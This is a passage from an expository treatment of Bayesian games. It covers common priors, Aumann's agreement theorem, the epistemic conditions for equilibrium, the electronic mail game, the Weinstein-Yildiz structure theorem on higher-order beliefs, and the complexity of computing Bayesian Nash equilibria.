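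To prove this, suppose it is common knowledge that person 1 gives the event E probability q₁ and person 2 gives it q₂. Then there is an event M that both people recognize whenever it happens, and throughout M their probabilities for E are q₁ and q₂. M divides into the different pieces of information that person 1 might have received. E has probability q₁ given each piece, so it has probability q₁ given M. M also divides into the pieces of information that person 2 might have received, so by the same argument E has probability q₂ given M. Because both people share a prior, E has only one probability given M, so q₁ = q₂.

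The two gamblers in the earlier die example began with the same odds but ended up assigning probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3 to a high number. They could differ because neither knew the other's probability. Suppose they both know that the first hears whether the number is even or odd, and the second hears whether it is prime. If they now announce their probabilities, the second gambler can tell from the 2/3 that the first heard "even", and the first can tell from the 1/3 that the second heard "prime". The only even prime is 2, so both now assign a probability of zero to a high number.

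Aumann noted that the result might count as evidence against common priors. Morris (1995), in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, developed this objection, arguing that apparently rational people disagree in public all the time and that a theory that rules this out will miss important features of the world. Morris also asked why economists let people's tastes differ without explanation but not their probabilities, when Leonard Savage's theory of choice derives both separately for each person.

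The argument from public disagreement is weaker than it looks. Lederman's *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree* shows that Aumann's proof uses several assumptions that the theorem's usual wording leaves out, including that the two people have common knowledge of which prior they share. Lederman constructs cases in which two people share a prior and have common knowledge of each other's current probabilities, but still disagree because this assumption fails. The gap also matters for a player looking for an equilibrium, because even if A's and B's beliefs come from the same prior, A cannot use its own prior to calculate B's beliefs unless it knows that B has the same one.

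Gul (1998), in *A Comment on Aumann's Bayesian View*, raised a more basic objection about what the common prior assumption means. Aumann had claimed in 1987 that equilibrium follows unavoidably from a Bayesian view of the world. Gul replied that if the states in the model merely represent the players' belief hierarchies, no one held a prior at an earlier stage, so an assumption about that prior has no clear meaning. If there was such a stage, the players must once have assigned probabilities to their own future actions, which Gul found problematic and far from Bayesian.

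In an example from Dekel and Gul, two people both know some fact, but neither knows whether the other knows it. Person 2's information is that the fact is true and that person 1 may or may not know it. It is odd to ask what person 1 would believe with the same information, because we would have to imagine person 1 not knowing whether person 1 knows the fact.

In his 1998 reply to Gul, which Lederman quotes, Aumann restated the principle that "differences in probabilities should reflect differences in information only". *Why the Empty Shells Were Not Fired* (Gilboa 1992) describes a bolder defence in a 1985 working paper by Aumann, which asked readers to imagine the players before they had learned even their own genes. Nothing would distinguish these "empty shells", so they would have to share a prior. Aumann dropped the argument after finding a flaw in it. Two shells could each believe "I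 am more likely than the other to become player 1". Their beliefs would be worded identically, yet they would disagree about who was more likely to become player 1.

*How to Make Sense of the Common Prior Assumption Under Incomplete Information* (Bonanno and Nehring, 1996) answered the objection about meaning by restating the assumption in terms of the players' present beliefs. Roughly, two players' beliefs could have come from a common prior if it can never be common knowledge that both expect to profit from the same bet against each other. In Peters's matching-pennies example, player 1 is always certain that their types match, while player 2 is always certain that they differ. Both would expect to profit from betting on whether the types match, so their beliefs fail this test and could not have come from a common prior.

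This gives the assumption a clear meaning but no reason to think it holds. The assumption is easiest to defend when there really was an earlier stage. Dekel and Gul describe two firms that may each take one soil sample from land that might contain oil. If published experiments show how often such land has oil and what samples to expect when it does, each firm can calculate what the other would conclude from any sample. Two firms that have only formed different opinions of each other have no such data.

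### Equilibrium without a common prior

A Bayesian Nash equilibrium does not require a common prior, but without one the players must know more. For two players with ten types each, a common prior is a table of 100 probabilities that sum to one, so 99 numbers determine it. Without a common prior, each of the 20 types has its own distribution over the ten rival types, which takes 180 numbers in total. To derive the equilibrium, the players would need common knowledge of all these beliefs as well as of the types and payoffs. A player cannot work out the other player's beliefs by conditioning its own prior, because those beliefs come from a different prior.

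Equilibrium also predicts less without a common prior, though it can still rule out some actions. An action is rationalizable if it survives the repeated removal of every action that is not a best response to any belief about the remaining actions. If an analyst can give the types any beliefs at all, the actions that can occur in some equilibrium are exactly the rationalizable ones, a result presented by Dekel and Gul and by Battigalli. Ziv Hellman reports that economists often defend the common prior on the ground that without it, "anything is possible", a view Hellman rejects in *Common Knowledge and Disparate Priors*.

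In the pricing game, this means a low-cost firm must cut its price, while an ordinary firm may cut or not. An ordinary firm that knew only that some set of beliefs was in equilibrium would have learned nothing about whether to cut.

### What is enough for players to be in equilibrium

In their 1995 paper, Aumann and Brandenburger worked out what players have to know for equilibrium to follow. Game theorists had long assumed that equilibrium required common knowledge of the game, and the two withdrew Aumann's 1987 claim that this assumption underlies all of game theory. By "know" they mean "give probability one", and a player is rational if it maximizes its expected payoff given its beliefs.

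The players' actions form a Nash equilibrium if each player is rational, knows its own payoffs, and knows what the others will do. Players don't need to know each other's payoffs or believe that the others are rational. In one example, Rowena and Colin both choose D in a coordination game, and each is certain that the other will. But Rowena also thinks there is an even chance that Colin considers her equally likely to choose C or D. In that case he should choose C, which would give him an average payoff of 1 instead of one half. Since Rowena is certain he will choose D, she thinks he may be making a mistake, but their actions still form an equilibrium.

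Players often do not know what the others will do and can only assign probabilities to it, which Aumann and Brandenburger call conjectures. With two players, the conjectures form a Nash equilibrium if each player knows the other's payoffs and conjecture and knows that the other is rational. Suppose the players are Rowena and Colin. Any action that Colin thinks Rowena might take must be a best response to her conjecture about him, because he knows her payoffs and her conjecture and knows that she is rational. The same holds for any action that Rowena thinks Colin might take. Each conjecture therefore gives positive probability only to best responses to the other conjecture, as a mixed equilibrium requires. Neither player needs to know that the other knows any of this.

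Three or more players need a common prior and common knowledge of the conjectures, in addition to knowing one another's payoffs and rationality. An example shows what can go wrong otherwise. Rowena and Colin play matching pennies, and a third player, Matt, chooses west or east without affecting them. West pays Matt 3 if their coins match and nothing if they differ, while east always pays him 2. Everyone thinks that Rowena and Colin are each equally likely to show heads or tails, but Matt also thinks that their coins will match three times in four. West is then worth 2.25 to him on average, so he chooses it, as the others expect.

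These beliefs are not an equilibrium. If Rowena and Colin each randomized independently, their coins would match only half the time, and west would be worth 1.5. Aumann and Brandenburger show that this can happen without a common prior, even if the payoffs, the players' rationality and their conjectures are all common knowledge. It can also happen with a common prior if every player knows the conjectures but they are not common knowledge. If the players have a common prior and their conjectures are common knowledge, they must share the same beliefs about what each individual will do and treat the others' choices as independent.

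Knowing what another player thinks is a demanding requirement, but Aumann and Brandenburger suggest how it might be met. A car buyer may know the statistics on how customers bargain, and know that the salesman relies on them. She then knows his conjecture about how she will bargain.

Players with private payoffs do not know each other's payoffs, so they do not satisfy the two-player condition directly. The result still applies if one treats whole strategies as the actions. The players must then know the average payoffs from the first form of the definition. These averages depend on every type's payoffs and on the prior, so the condition again requires most of the original list. The condition for actions is easier to extend to private payoffs, because each player must know the others' strategies but not the reasons for them.

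Aumann and Brandenburger stress that their conditions are sufficient but not necessary, since players can also reach an equilibrium by accident. The conditions describe players who already have certain beliefs, without specifying how players form those beliefs or what they should do.

In the quantity game, suppose firm 1 knows that firm 2 produces 3 on average, and firm 2 knows that firm 1 produces 4.5. If each best responds, they produce the equilibrium quantities found earlier, even if firm 1 knows nothing about firm 2's costs and firm 2 knows nothing about firm 1's beliefs. But neither could have worked out the other's output from its own profit figures. Firm 1 can work out from them only that it should produce 6 minus half of firm 2's average output, whatever that average is. To work out that the average is 3, firm 1 would need to know firm 2's possible costs and their probabilities,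 and also that firm 2 expects it to produce 4.5.

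## Why the same private belief can call for different equilibrium actions

The pricing game showed that a change in firm B's beliefs alone can change what firm A should do in equilibrium. We can calculate the size of this effect in a second version of the quantity game.

### A second quantity game

Two firms again sell at a price of 12 minus their combined output, and firm 2's cost per unit is again 0 or 3 with equal probability. This time firm 1's cost is also 0 or 3 with equal probability, independently of firm 2's, and each firm knows only its own. A firm with cost c that expects its rival to produce m on average does best to produce

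q(c) = 6 − c/2 − m/2.

The average cost is 1.5, so each firm's average output is 5.25 minus half of the other's. Both averages must therefore be 3.5, which gives

q(0) = 6 − 1.75 = 4.25,

q(3) = 4.5 − 1.75 = 2.75.

In the earlier game, firm 1 had a cost of 0 and considered firm 2's two possible costs equally likely. A firm 1 with a cost of 0 has the same payoff function and belief here, but it should now produce 4.25 instead of 4.5 because firm 2's belief is different. Firm 2 used to be certain that firm 1's cost was 0. Now it thinks the cost may be 3, so it expects firm 1 to produce less and raises its own average output from 3 to 3.5. Firm 1's best response is therefore to produce less.

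More generally, suppose it is common knowledge that firm 2 assigns probability *p* to firm 1 having a cost of 3. The same equations then give a firm 1 with no costs an equilibrium output of 4.5 − *p*/2, which ranges from 4 to 4.5. A formula that used only firm 1's own cost and its belief about firm 2's cost would return the same number for every *p*, so it could not be right in both games.

If firm 1 mistakenly produced 4.5 in the second game, it would lose little, earning 18 instead of 18.06. In games where players need to coordinate, the same kind of ignorance can reduce a player's payoff much more.

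### The electronic mail game

*The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein, 1989) describes two players who must coordinate when only one of them learns which game they are playing. *Finite-Order Implications of Any Equilibrium* (Weinstein and Yildiz, 2004) uses a version in which each player either attacks or holds back. Conditions are equally likely to be good or bad, and a player's payoffs are as follows.

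| | Other attacks | Other holds back |
|---|---|---|
| **Attack in good conditions** | 2 | −3 |
| **Attack in bad conditions** | −2 | −7 |
| **Hold back** | 0 | 0 |

In good conditions, attacking is worthwhile if the other player attacks with probability above 3/5. If it were common knowledge that conditions were good, both players attacking would be an equilibrium, and so would both holding back.

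Only player 1 learns whether the conditions are good. If they are, player 1's computer automatically sends a message to player 2's computer. Each computer answers every message it receives, but each message has an even chance of being lost, and the exchange stops when one is lost. Each player sees how many messages their own computer has sent and received, and then chooses an action.

One can work out what they do by starting with a player who knows that conditions are bad:

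- If conditions are bad, player 1 holds back, because attacking brings a loss whatever player 2 does.
- Suppose player 2's computer has received nothing. Either conditions are bad, which had a probability of 1/2, or they are good and the first message disappeared, which had a probability of 1/4. Player 2 therefore gives bad conditions a probability of 2/3. Player 1 holds back in bad conditions, so attacking earns player 2 at most 2/3 × (−7) + 1/3 × 2 = −4, and player 2 holds back.
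- Suppose player 1's computer has sent one message and received no answer. Either the message disappeared, or it arrived and the answer disappeared. The first case is twice as likely, so player 1 thinks with probability 2/3 that player 2 has received nothing and will hold back. Attacking earns at most 2/3 × (−3) + 1/3 × 2 = −4/3, so player 1 holds back too.
- Suppose player 2's computer has sent one answer and heard nothing more. Player 2 thinks with probability 2/3 that the answer disappeared, in which case player 1 is in the position just described and holds back. Player 2 therefore does the same.

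The last argument can be repeated for any number of messages. A player thinks its own last message is more likely to have been lost than the reply. If its own message was lost, the previous step shows that the other player will hold back, so the player holds back too. In the only equilibrium, both players always hold back.

A more reliable connection does not help. If each message disappears with probability ε, a player whose last message got no reply thinks with probability 1/(2 − ε) that the message disappeared. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rubinstein's Proof* shows this with slightly different payoffs. The probability is above one half however small ε is, so the expected payoff from attacking is less than ½ × 2 + ½ × (−3) = −½. If one message in a thousand disappeared, the computers would send about a thousand messages on average in good conditions, and both players would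 still hold back.

Once player 2's computer has received a message, player 2 knows that conditions are good. When the reply arrives, player 1 knows that player 2 knows. Each further message adds another order of knowledge, but no finite number of messages makes the good conditions common knowledge. After a hundred messages, a player has the same payoffs, the same first-order belief and many of the same higher-order beliefs as a player for whom good conditions are common knowledge, but only the player with common knowledge can attack in equilibrium.

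Weinstein and Yildiz then reverse the outcome by changing something both players may know to be irrelevant. The alternative to good conditions is now excellent conditions instead of bad ones. In excellent conditions, attacking yields 6 if the other player attacks and 1 if not, so player 1 attacks whatever player 2 does. If player 2's computer receives nothing, player 2 assigns probability 2/3 to excellent conditions, so attacking yields at least 2/3 × 6 + 1/3 × (−3) = 3. If player 1's computer sends one message and gets no answer, player 1 expects player 2 to attack with probability at least 2/3, so attacking yields at least 2/3 × 2 + 1/3 × (−3) = 1/3. By the same induction as before, everyone attacks.

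This reversal works only if messages disappear more than a third of the time, because a player needs to be at least 3/5 sure that the other will attack. If each message has an even chance of disappearing, a player whose computer has exchanged a hundred messages should hold back in one game and attack in the other, even though in both games that player knows that conditions are good, that the other player knows it, and so on for about a hundred orders.

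### Rationalizable actions for players with private information

These games are examples of a general result about rationalizable actions. *Interim correlated rationalizability* (Dekel, Fudenberg and Morris, 2007) adapts repeated elimination to players with private information.

Let θ be the payoff state, meaning whatever determines the payoffs, such as good or bad conditions. Every type starts with all its actions. In each round, an action survives for type tᵢ only if it is a best response to some probability distribution over the state, the other players' types and the other players' actions. The distribution has to meet two conditions:

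- It must agree with tᵢ's own beliefs about the state and the others' types.
- It may give positive probability to an action of another type only if that action has survived for that type so far.

The actions that survive every round include every action the type could take in a Bayesian Nash equilibrium. Dekel and colleagues show that the actions that survive the first *k* rounds depend only on the first *k* orders of belief.

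If good conditions are common knowledge in the attack game, both actions are rationalizable. In each version with messages, each type has only one rationalizable action.

### The structure theorem

Weinstein and Yildiz proved in *A Structure Theorem for Rationalizability with Application to Robust Predictions of Refinements* (2007) that something similar happens in every game with finitely many players and actions, provided that the set of possible payoffs is rich enough. Richness here means that for each action of each player, some possible state makes that action strictly better than the player's other actions, whatever anyone else does.

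Suppose an action is rationalizable for a type in a model with finitely many types. Under the richness assumption, for every number *k* there is another type whose first *k* orders of belief are as close as one likes to the original type's, but for whom that action is the only rationalizable one. The same action is also the only rationalizable one for all types sufficiently close to the new type. Since equilibrium actions are always rationalizable, the new type must take that action in any equilibrium.

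The proof constructs the new type from the bottom up. With two players, it starts from types of player 2 who are each certain that a particular action is dominant and therefore take it. Suppose that some action of player 1 is the unique best response to a belief about the state and player 2's action. For example, attacking might be the unique best response if player 1 believes that conditions are good and that player 2 will attack. Weinstein and Yildiz replace the belief that player 2 will attack with the belief that player 2 is certain that conditions are excellent. Player 1 still believes that conditions are good, so its first-order belief is unchanged. But it now knows that player 2 will attack, so attacking is its only rationalizable action.

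The same step can then start from the newly constructed types instead of the dominant ones. Each repetition preserves one more order of the original type's beliefs. Weinstein and Yildiz need small changes to the lower orders only to break ties between equally good actions.

Weinstein and Yildiz frame the theorem as a problem for a researcher who can observe only finitely many orders of a player's beliefs. The researcher can never rule out a rationalizable action, however many orders they observe and whatever theory they use to choose among equilibria. A player who knows only part of their own belief hierarchy is in the same position. Weinstein and Yildiz think such partial knowledge is likely, since people probably have their beliefs "only partially articulated in their own minds".

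Their 2004 paper addresses local beliefs more directly. Suppose the equilibrium is already fixed for every possible hierarchy of beliefs. Someone who knows only the first *k* orders of a player's beliefs can then rule out, apart from ties, only the actions removed in the first *k* rounds of elimination. A player with only a first-order belief (*k* = 1) can therefore discard actions that no belief about the others' behavior would justify, but any other action might be its equilibrium action.

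A common prior does not solve the player's problem, because it places almost no restriction on any finite number of orders of beliefs. The 2004 paper obtains virtually the same results when it allows only models with finitely many types and a common prior. Both versions of the attack game also have a common prior.

Weinstein and Yildiz also show that arbitrarily close to every type there is one with a single rationalizable action, which stays the same under small changes in that type's beliefs. Types with several rationalizable actions are exceptional in this sense, and they lie on the boundaries between regions where different actions are the only rationalizable ones. A choice may therefore look open to a player even though the player's full belief hierarchy leaves only one rationalizable action. Weinstein and Yildiz warn that their result does not mean types with several rationalizable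 actions are rare, since that would depend on how one measured the set of types.

### Which beliefs count as close

Kajii and Morris had reached a less pessimistic conclusion in 1997 by comparing models by their prior probabilities instead of the beliefs that players hold after learning their types. In both versions of the attack game, the prior probability of good conditions is only one half, so by their standard neither version resembles a game in which good conditions are certain. If a similar model must give good conditions a prior probability close to one, there are still similar models in which everyone must hold back, but none in which everyone must attack.

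Weinstein and Yildiz reply that this measure makes sense only where there really was an earlier stage with known odds, and that otherwise only the players' present beliefs should count.

The same sensitivity arises without automatic messages. Weinstein and Yildiz discuss a model by Carlsson and van Damme in which a player who attacks gets θ if the other player also attacks and θ − 1 if not, while a player who holds back gets 0. If θ is common knowledge and lies between 0 and 1, there are two equilibria without randomization. Carlsson and van Damme instead let each player observe θ with a small private error. Under mild conditions, a player's only rationalizable action is then to attack if its reading is above 1/2 and hold back if it is below.

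A player's own reading is not always enough to apply this rule. Morris and Shin added a public signal about θ and found that the cutoff approaches 1 when the public signal is very low and 0 when it is very high. A player with an accurate private reading of 0.4 should therefore attack in the first case and hold back in the second. Although the private reading is much more accurate than the public signal, the public signal matters because both players see it, so it affects what each expects the other to do.

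### Quantity competition among many firms

In *Sensitivity of Equilibrium Behavior to Higher-Order Beliefs in Nice Games* (2011), Weinstein and Yildiz dropped the richness assumption for games, such as quantity competition, in which players choose from a continuous range and always have a single best response. This addresses the possible objection that the assumption is entirely responsible for the result, since it lets players imagine wildly different payoffs.

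In one example, identical firms with a constant cost per unit choose how much to produce. It is common knowledge that demand lies within a tiny margin of its true value. The firms also know the exact value, know that the others know it, and so on up to any finite order one chooses, but not at every order. If there are enough firms, any output from zero up to a monopolist's output can still be a firm's equilibrium output, whichever equilibrium one selects in advance. The only safe prediction is that no firm produces more than a monopolist would, which follows from profit maximization alone.

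Suppose five firms each choose how much to produce, and the price exceeds each firm's unit cost by 12 minus total output. If the other four produce Q in total, a firm's best response is 6 − Q/2, or zero if that is negative. In equilibrium each firm produces 2, since 6 − 8/2 = 2, while a monopolist would produce 6.

A firm that thinks the 12 is 12.2 and expects its rivals to produce 2 each would produce 2.1. A second firm knows the figure is 12 but believes all four of its rivals are like the first, so it expects them to produce 8.4 in total and would produce 1.8 itself. A third believes all of its rivals are like the second, and so on.

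| Orders of correct belief about demand | Expected output of each rival | Own output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2.1 |
| 1 | 2.1 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| 5 | 3.6 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | 6 |

The firm in the last row knows the demand, believes that its rivals know it, and has correct beliefs about demand through six orders, yet it produces three times the usual equilibrium output. The deviation doubles at each step because the four rivals change their output together and the firm changes its own by half of their total change. A smaller initial error would reach the same extremes after more steps.

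The result depends on how the market grows. Weinstein and Yildiz point to work by Börgers and Janssen, who add consumers as well as firms. If that market is stable, meaning that repeated best responses to the last price converge, repeated elimination leaves a single outcome and higher-order beliefs no longer matter much.

### When higher orders matter little

With two firms, the effect of the same small error shrinks toward zero as it passes from one firm's expectations to the other's. If the price exceeds unit cost by 12 minus total output, each firm produces 4 in equilibrium. A firm that mistakes the 12 for 12.2 and expects its rival to produce 4 will produce 4.1. A firm that expects its rival to produce 4.1 will produce 3.95, and a firm that expects 3.95 will produce 4.025.

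Weinstein and Yildiz (2006), in *Impact of Higher-Order Uncertainty*, derive the exact weight of each order when two firms have no costs and are unsure of the demand level θ. Firm 1's best response is half its expectation of θ minus half its expectation of firm 2's output. Firm 2's output obeys the same rule. Substituting one rule into the other again and again gives

q₁ = E₁[θ]/2 − E₁E₂[θ]/4 + E₁E₂E₁[θ]/8 − …,

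where E₁[θ] is what firm 1 expects θ to be and E₁E₂[θ] is what firm 1 thinks firm 2 expects it to be. Each further order counts half as much as the one before.

The same substitution works for the games with private costs. If c₁ and c₂ are the two firms' costs, firm 1 produces

q₁ = (12 − c₁)/2 − (12 − E₁[c₂])/4 + (12 − E₁E₂[c₁])/8 − ….

When firm 1's cost is 0, the first two terms are 6 and 2.625 in both quantity games. The third term depends on what firm 1 thinks firm 2 expects firm 1's cost to be. That expected cost is 0 in the first game and 1.5 in the second, so the third term is 1.5 in the first game and 1.3125 in the second. This accounts for 0.1875 of the 0.25 difference between firm 1's outputs in the two games, and the later terms account for the rest.

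Local beliefs therefore narrow down firm 1's output here, as long as firm 1 also knows how firm 2's profits work and that firm 2 maximizes them. Stopping after the first two terms leaves

q₁ = 3.375 + ¼ E₁E₂[q₁],

where the last part is what firm 1 thinks firm 2 expects firm 1 to produce. No firm would ever produce more than 6, so firm 1's output must be between 3.375 and 4.875. Each further order of belief that firm 1 learns halves the width of this range.

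Weinstein and Yildiz generalize this with a condition they call global stability under uncertainty. It requires that when a player's belief about the others' actions changes, its best response changes by at most *b* times as much, for some fixed *b* below 1. If two types then agree on their first *k* orders of belief, their equilibrium actions differ by at most bᵏD, where D is the largest difference between any two equilibrium actions of a player. If every player also always has a single best response, there is only one equilibrium.

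In the two-firm game, *b* is one half and D is at most 6, so ten orders of belief are enough to determine a firm's output to within 0.01. Weinstein and Yildiz caution that the required number may be too high to be useful in practice. The condition is also strict, because with linear demand and *n* firms the relevant slope is (*n* − 1)/2, which reaches 1 with just three firms.

A game can have a simple equilibrium formula without being safe in this sense. In another of their examples, each player wants its action to equal θ plus *b* times the other player's action. Each sees a private signal x, from which it expects θ to be vx, with v between 0 and 1. If *b* is 1.5 and v is 0.5, in one equilibrium each player chooses 2x. But the weight on each further order of expectation is 1.5 times the weight on the previous one. The formula gives a finite answer only because the expectations in this model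 halve at every order. If the players' real higher-order beliefs differ from those in the model, the formula can be badly wrong.

### Players with identical hierarchies

So far, the difficulty has been that players know too few orders of belief, but sometimes even the whole infinite hierarchy is not enough to determine a player's equilibrium action. In an example from Dekel and colleagues, player 1 chooses Up or Down, player 2 chooses Left or Right, and the state is A or B. Down always gives player 1 a payoff of 3/5. Up gives player 1 a payoff of 1 if player 2 chooses Left in state A or Right in state B, and 0 otherwise. Player 2's payoff is always 0, so any choice is a best response. Both players think the two states are equally likely, and this is common knowledge.

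If each player has only one type, player 2's choice cannot vary with the state, and Up gives player 1 an average payoff of 1/2. Player 1 therefore chooses Down in every equilibrium.

Now suppose each player also has a private signal, red or blue, with the following joint probabilities.

| | A, player 2 red | A, player 2 blue | B, player 2 red | B, player 2 blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 red** | 1/6 | 1/12 | 1/12 | 1/6 |
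| **Player 1 blue** | 1/12 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/12 |

Neither signal is informative about the state by itself. The probabilities in each row sum to 1/4 for state A and 1/4 for state B, and player 2's signals have the same property. Every type therefore assigns each state probability 1/2, is certain that the other player does too, and so on at every order. But the two signals together are informative, because state A has probability 2/3 if they match and 1/3 if they differ.

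If player 2 chooses Left after red and Right after blue, then for a red player 1, Up succeeds with probability (1/6 + 1/6) / (1/2) = 2/3. This is more than 3/5, so Up is better. For a blue player 1, Up succeeds with probability 1/3, so Down is better. This is an equilibrium in which two types of player 1 have the same payoffs and the same hierarchy of beliefs about the state but take different actions.

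Ely and Pęski (2006) conclude in *Hierarchies of belief and interim rationalizability* that ordinary hierarchies do not fully describe what players know. For two players, they replace ordinary hierarchies with hierarchies of conditional beliefs, which include what a player would think about the state if it learned the other's type. Dekel and colleagues keep the ordinary hierarchies and use a more permissive definition of rationalizability, which lets player 1 suspect a link between player 2's action and the state even if the model contains no signals that could produce one. Types with the same hierarchy then always have the same rationalizable actions. However, under this definition Up counts as rationalizable in the game without signals, where it is never an equilibrium action.

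### How much richness the theorem needs

The richness assumption amounts to dropping all common knowledge about payoffs. Penta (2013), in *On the structure of rationalizability for arbitrary spaces of uncertainty*, argues that this is often too strong. In an auction, it would require a possible state in which an otherwise senseless bid is a bidder's best choice. Bidders could then no longer take for granted that everyone understood the rules or preferred to pay less.

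Penta asks what happens if some of these facts remain common knowledge. The construction starts with the actions that are dominant in some possible state. It then repeatedly adds every action that is the unique best response to some belief about the state and the actions already included, until none remain to add. Suppose an action is rationalizable for a type, belongs to the resulting set, and can be justified by a belief about other actions in the set. Then there are types arbitrarily close to the original for which it is the only rationalizable action. The theorem does not apply to actions outside the set, so a player or analyst may be able to make firmer predictions about them.

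The set can include every action even when the richness assumption fails. Penta describes two people who each propose a quantity of a public good, chosen from 0, ¼, ½, ¾ and 1, after which society provides the average. Both want the average to be as close as possible to an ideal level, which is one of the same five numbers. Proposing 0 is dominant when the ideal is 0, and proposing 1 is dominant when the ideal is 1. No other proposal is ever dominant, so the richness assumption fails. But someone who thinks the ideal is ¼ and expects the other person to propose 0 should propose ½, and similar beliefs justify ¼ and ¾. All five proposals therefore belong to the set, and the structure theorem applies in full without anyone having to consider unusual payoffs.

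Games with several moves need a different treatment because two strategies may differ only at a point that play never reaches, so neither can be strictly better than the other, whatever the opponents do. *Higher Order Uncertainty and Information* (Penta, 2012) studies such games when players can have private information about payoffs. According to *Robust Predictions in Dynamic Games with Incomplete Information* (Wang, 2026), Penta's work extended the structure theorem to these games under an adapted richness assumption. It used weak rationalizability, which assumes that players act rationally throughout the game and that, at the start, it is common belief that they will.

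Wang drops the richness assumption and finds that the theorem still applies if and only if every weakly rationalizable strategy of every type is the only weakly rationalizable strategy for some type with the same information about payoffs. When this condition fails, sharper predictions can still hold after small changes in higher-order beliefs. Strong rationalizability gives one such prediction. It requires a player who sees an unexpected move to keep assuming that the opponents are rational for as long as their moves allow it. Under richness, this assumption rules nothing out, because any strategy of an opponent would be rational in some state.

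Uncertainty about the order of moves can even sharpen a prediction. In one of Wang's applications, two players each choose an action but are unsure whether one of them will see the other's choice first. If it is common knowledge that a particular player can never move second, the sharpest robust prediction can be the outcome that would result if this player moved first and the other saw the move. The players then have much less to resolve about each other's beliefs, but only because they share this knowledge about the order of moves.

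### Players who may not reason without end

The structure theorem also assumes that all players form beliefs at every order, and that this is common belief among them. Heifetz and Kets (2018), in *Robust multiplicity with a grain of naiveté*, relax this assumption very slightly. Their players reason without limit, believe that others do, and so on for many orders, but far up the belief hierarchy someone considers it possible that a player stops reasoning after finitely many steps.

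In one example, a player who invests gets θ if the other player also invests and θ − 1 if not, while a player who doesn't invest gets 0. The state θ is either 2 or −1. A player who gives θ = 2 a probability between 1/3 and 2/3 should invest only if the other player will. If that player thinks only about θ and treats the other's behavior as unpredictable, it could therefore justify either action, and small changes in its beliefs about θ do not alter this. Someone who expects to face such a player cannot predict its action, and so may also have two justifiable actions. This uncertainty spreads up through the orders of belief, as holding back did in the electronic mail game, and reaches even players whose own reasoning has no limit. Small changes in their beliefs then no longer single out one action.

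Heifetz and Kets prove that, for a class of games, every strict Bayesian Nash equilibrium is robust in this setting. An equilibrium is strict if each type would do strictly worse by switching actions. An analyst who has reason to expect one of these equilibria can therefore rely on it without knowing the players' beliefs at every order. But because all the strict equilibria are robust, the analyst cannot use robustness to choose among them.

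## How hard the equilibrium is to compute when the whole game is known

Suppose an agent knows the whole game, including every type's payoffs and beliefs, and can count on the other players knowing it too. It no longer has to guess the others' beliefs at any order, but it still has to calculate the equilibrium, and in some games this would take far too long.

### Treating each type as a separate player

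Suppose two players each have ten possible types, with two actions available to each type. A strategy picks an action for every type, so each player has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 strategies, not counting randomized ones. A payoff table covering every pair of strategies would have 1,024 × 1,024 cells, or more than a million. Each extra type doubles the number of strategies a player has, so with 50 types each player would have more than 10¹⁵.

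Selten's idea of treating every type as a separate player, which earlier helped to prove that an equilibrium exists, also gives a much shorter description of the game. Kanellopoulos and Melissourgos (2026), in *Tight Inapproximability for Generalized Circuits*, write it out for two players. Each type t of player 1 plays a small game with each type s of player 2. If t takes action a and s takes action b, then t gets

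p(s | t) u₁(a, b, t, s),

and s gets

p(t | s) u₂(a, b, t, s).

Type t takes the same action in all its small games, and two types of the same player never play each other. The total payoff for t is the sum of p(s | t) u₁(a, b, t, s) over all types s of the other player, which is exactly its expected payoff in the original game. An equilibrium among the types is therefore a Bayesian Nash equilibrium of the original game, and vice versa. The game among the types is a polymatrix game, in which each player's payoff is the sum of its payoffs from two-player games.

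In the pricing game, an ordinary A thinks that B is equally likely to be ordinary or low-cost, so it counts half of its usual profit against each of them:

| | This type of B holds | This type of B cuts |
|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary A holds** | 2 | 0 |
| **Ordinary A cuts** | 1 | 0.5 |

If an ordinary B holds and a low-cost B cuts, an ordinary A earns 2 + 0 = 2 by holding and 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 by cutting, as before. The two players in a small game can weight their opponent's types differently. An ordinary B is certain that A is ordinary, so it gives full weight to its profit when facing an ordinary A and none to its profit when facing a low-cost A.

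With ten types on each side, the new game has 20 players and 100 small games. Each small game has four cells with two payoffs each, so 800 numbers describe the whole game. Kanellopoulos and Melissourgos extend the method to more than two players if each player's payoff is a sum of parts that each involve only one other player. Otherwise a type's payoff depends on combinations of the other players' types and actions, which tables for pairs cannot express.

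A best response takes very little computation in this game. If a type knows the rival's strategy, meaning the probability with which each of the ten rival types takes each action, the expected payoff from one of its own actions is a sum of 20 terms, one for each combination of rival type and rival action. The type computes this sum for each of its two actions and chooses the action with the larger sum. Checking whether a proposed pair of strategies is an equilibrium takes only 40 sums, two for each of the 20 types, but the check does not provide a way to find which strategies to propose.

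### NP-hardness and PPAD

Computer scientists usually call a problem tractable if some algorithm solves every case of it in polynomial time. This means the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the problem's description. Trying every strategy does not meet this standard, because the number of steps doubles with each new type.

NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which every yes answer has a proof that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield a polynomial-time algorithm for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe that no NP-hard problem has a polynomial-time algorithm. A problem is NP-complete if it is NP-hard and belongs to NP.

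This standard does not fit the search for an equilibrium in which players may randomize, because every finite game has one, so the answer to whether one exists is always yes. According to the survey *Computer Science and Game Theory*, if finding a Nash equilibrium were NP-complete, then NP would equal coNP. "No" answers to NP problems would then also have proofs that can be checked quickly, which few computer scientists expect.

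Christos Papadimitriou defined PPAD, a class of search problems that always have a solution. Its standard example involves a huge set of points joined by arrows, with at most one arrow into each point and one out of it. A short program gives the neighbours of any point. Given one point where a line of arrows starts, the task is to find another point where a line starts or ends. Such a point must exist, since the line cannot go on forever or return to a point it has already visited. But if each point has a label of 100 binary digits, the line may pass through as many as 2¹⁰⁰ points.

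Chen, Deng and Teng proved that finding a Nash equilibrium of a two-player game is PPAD-complete, as Shimizu (2026) recounts in *FIXP-Completeness in Second-Price Auctions*. This means the problem is in PPAD and is at least as hard as every other problem in that class. An ordinary two-player game is a Bayesian game with one type per player, so finding a Bayesian Nash equilibrium is at least as hard. PPAD-completeness is weaker evidence of difficulty than NP-hardness, but computer scientists still doubt that a polynomial-time algorithm exists.

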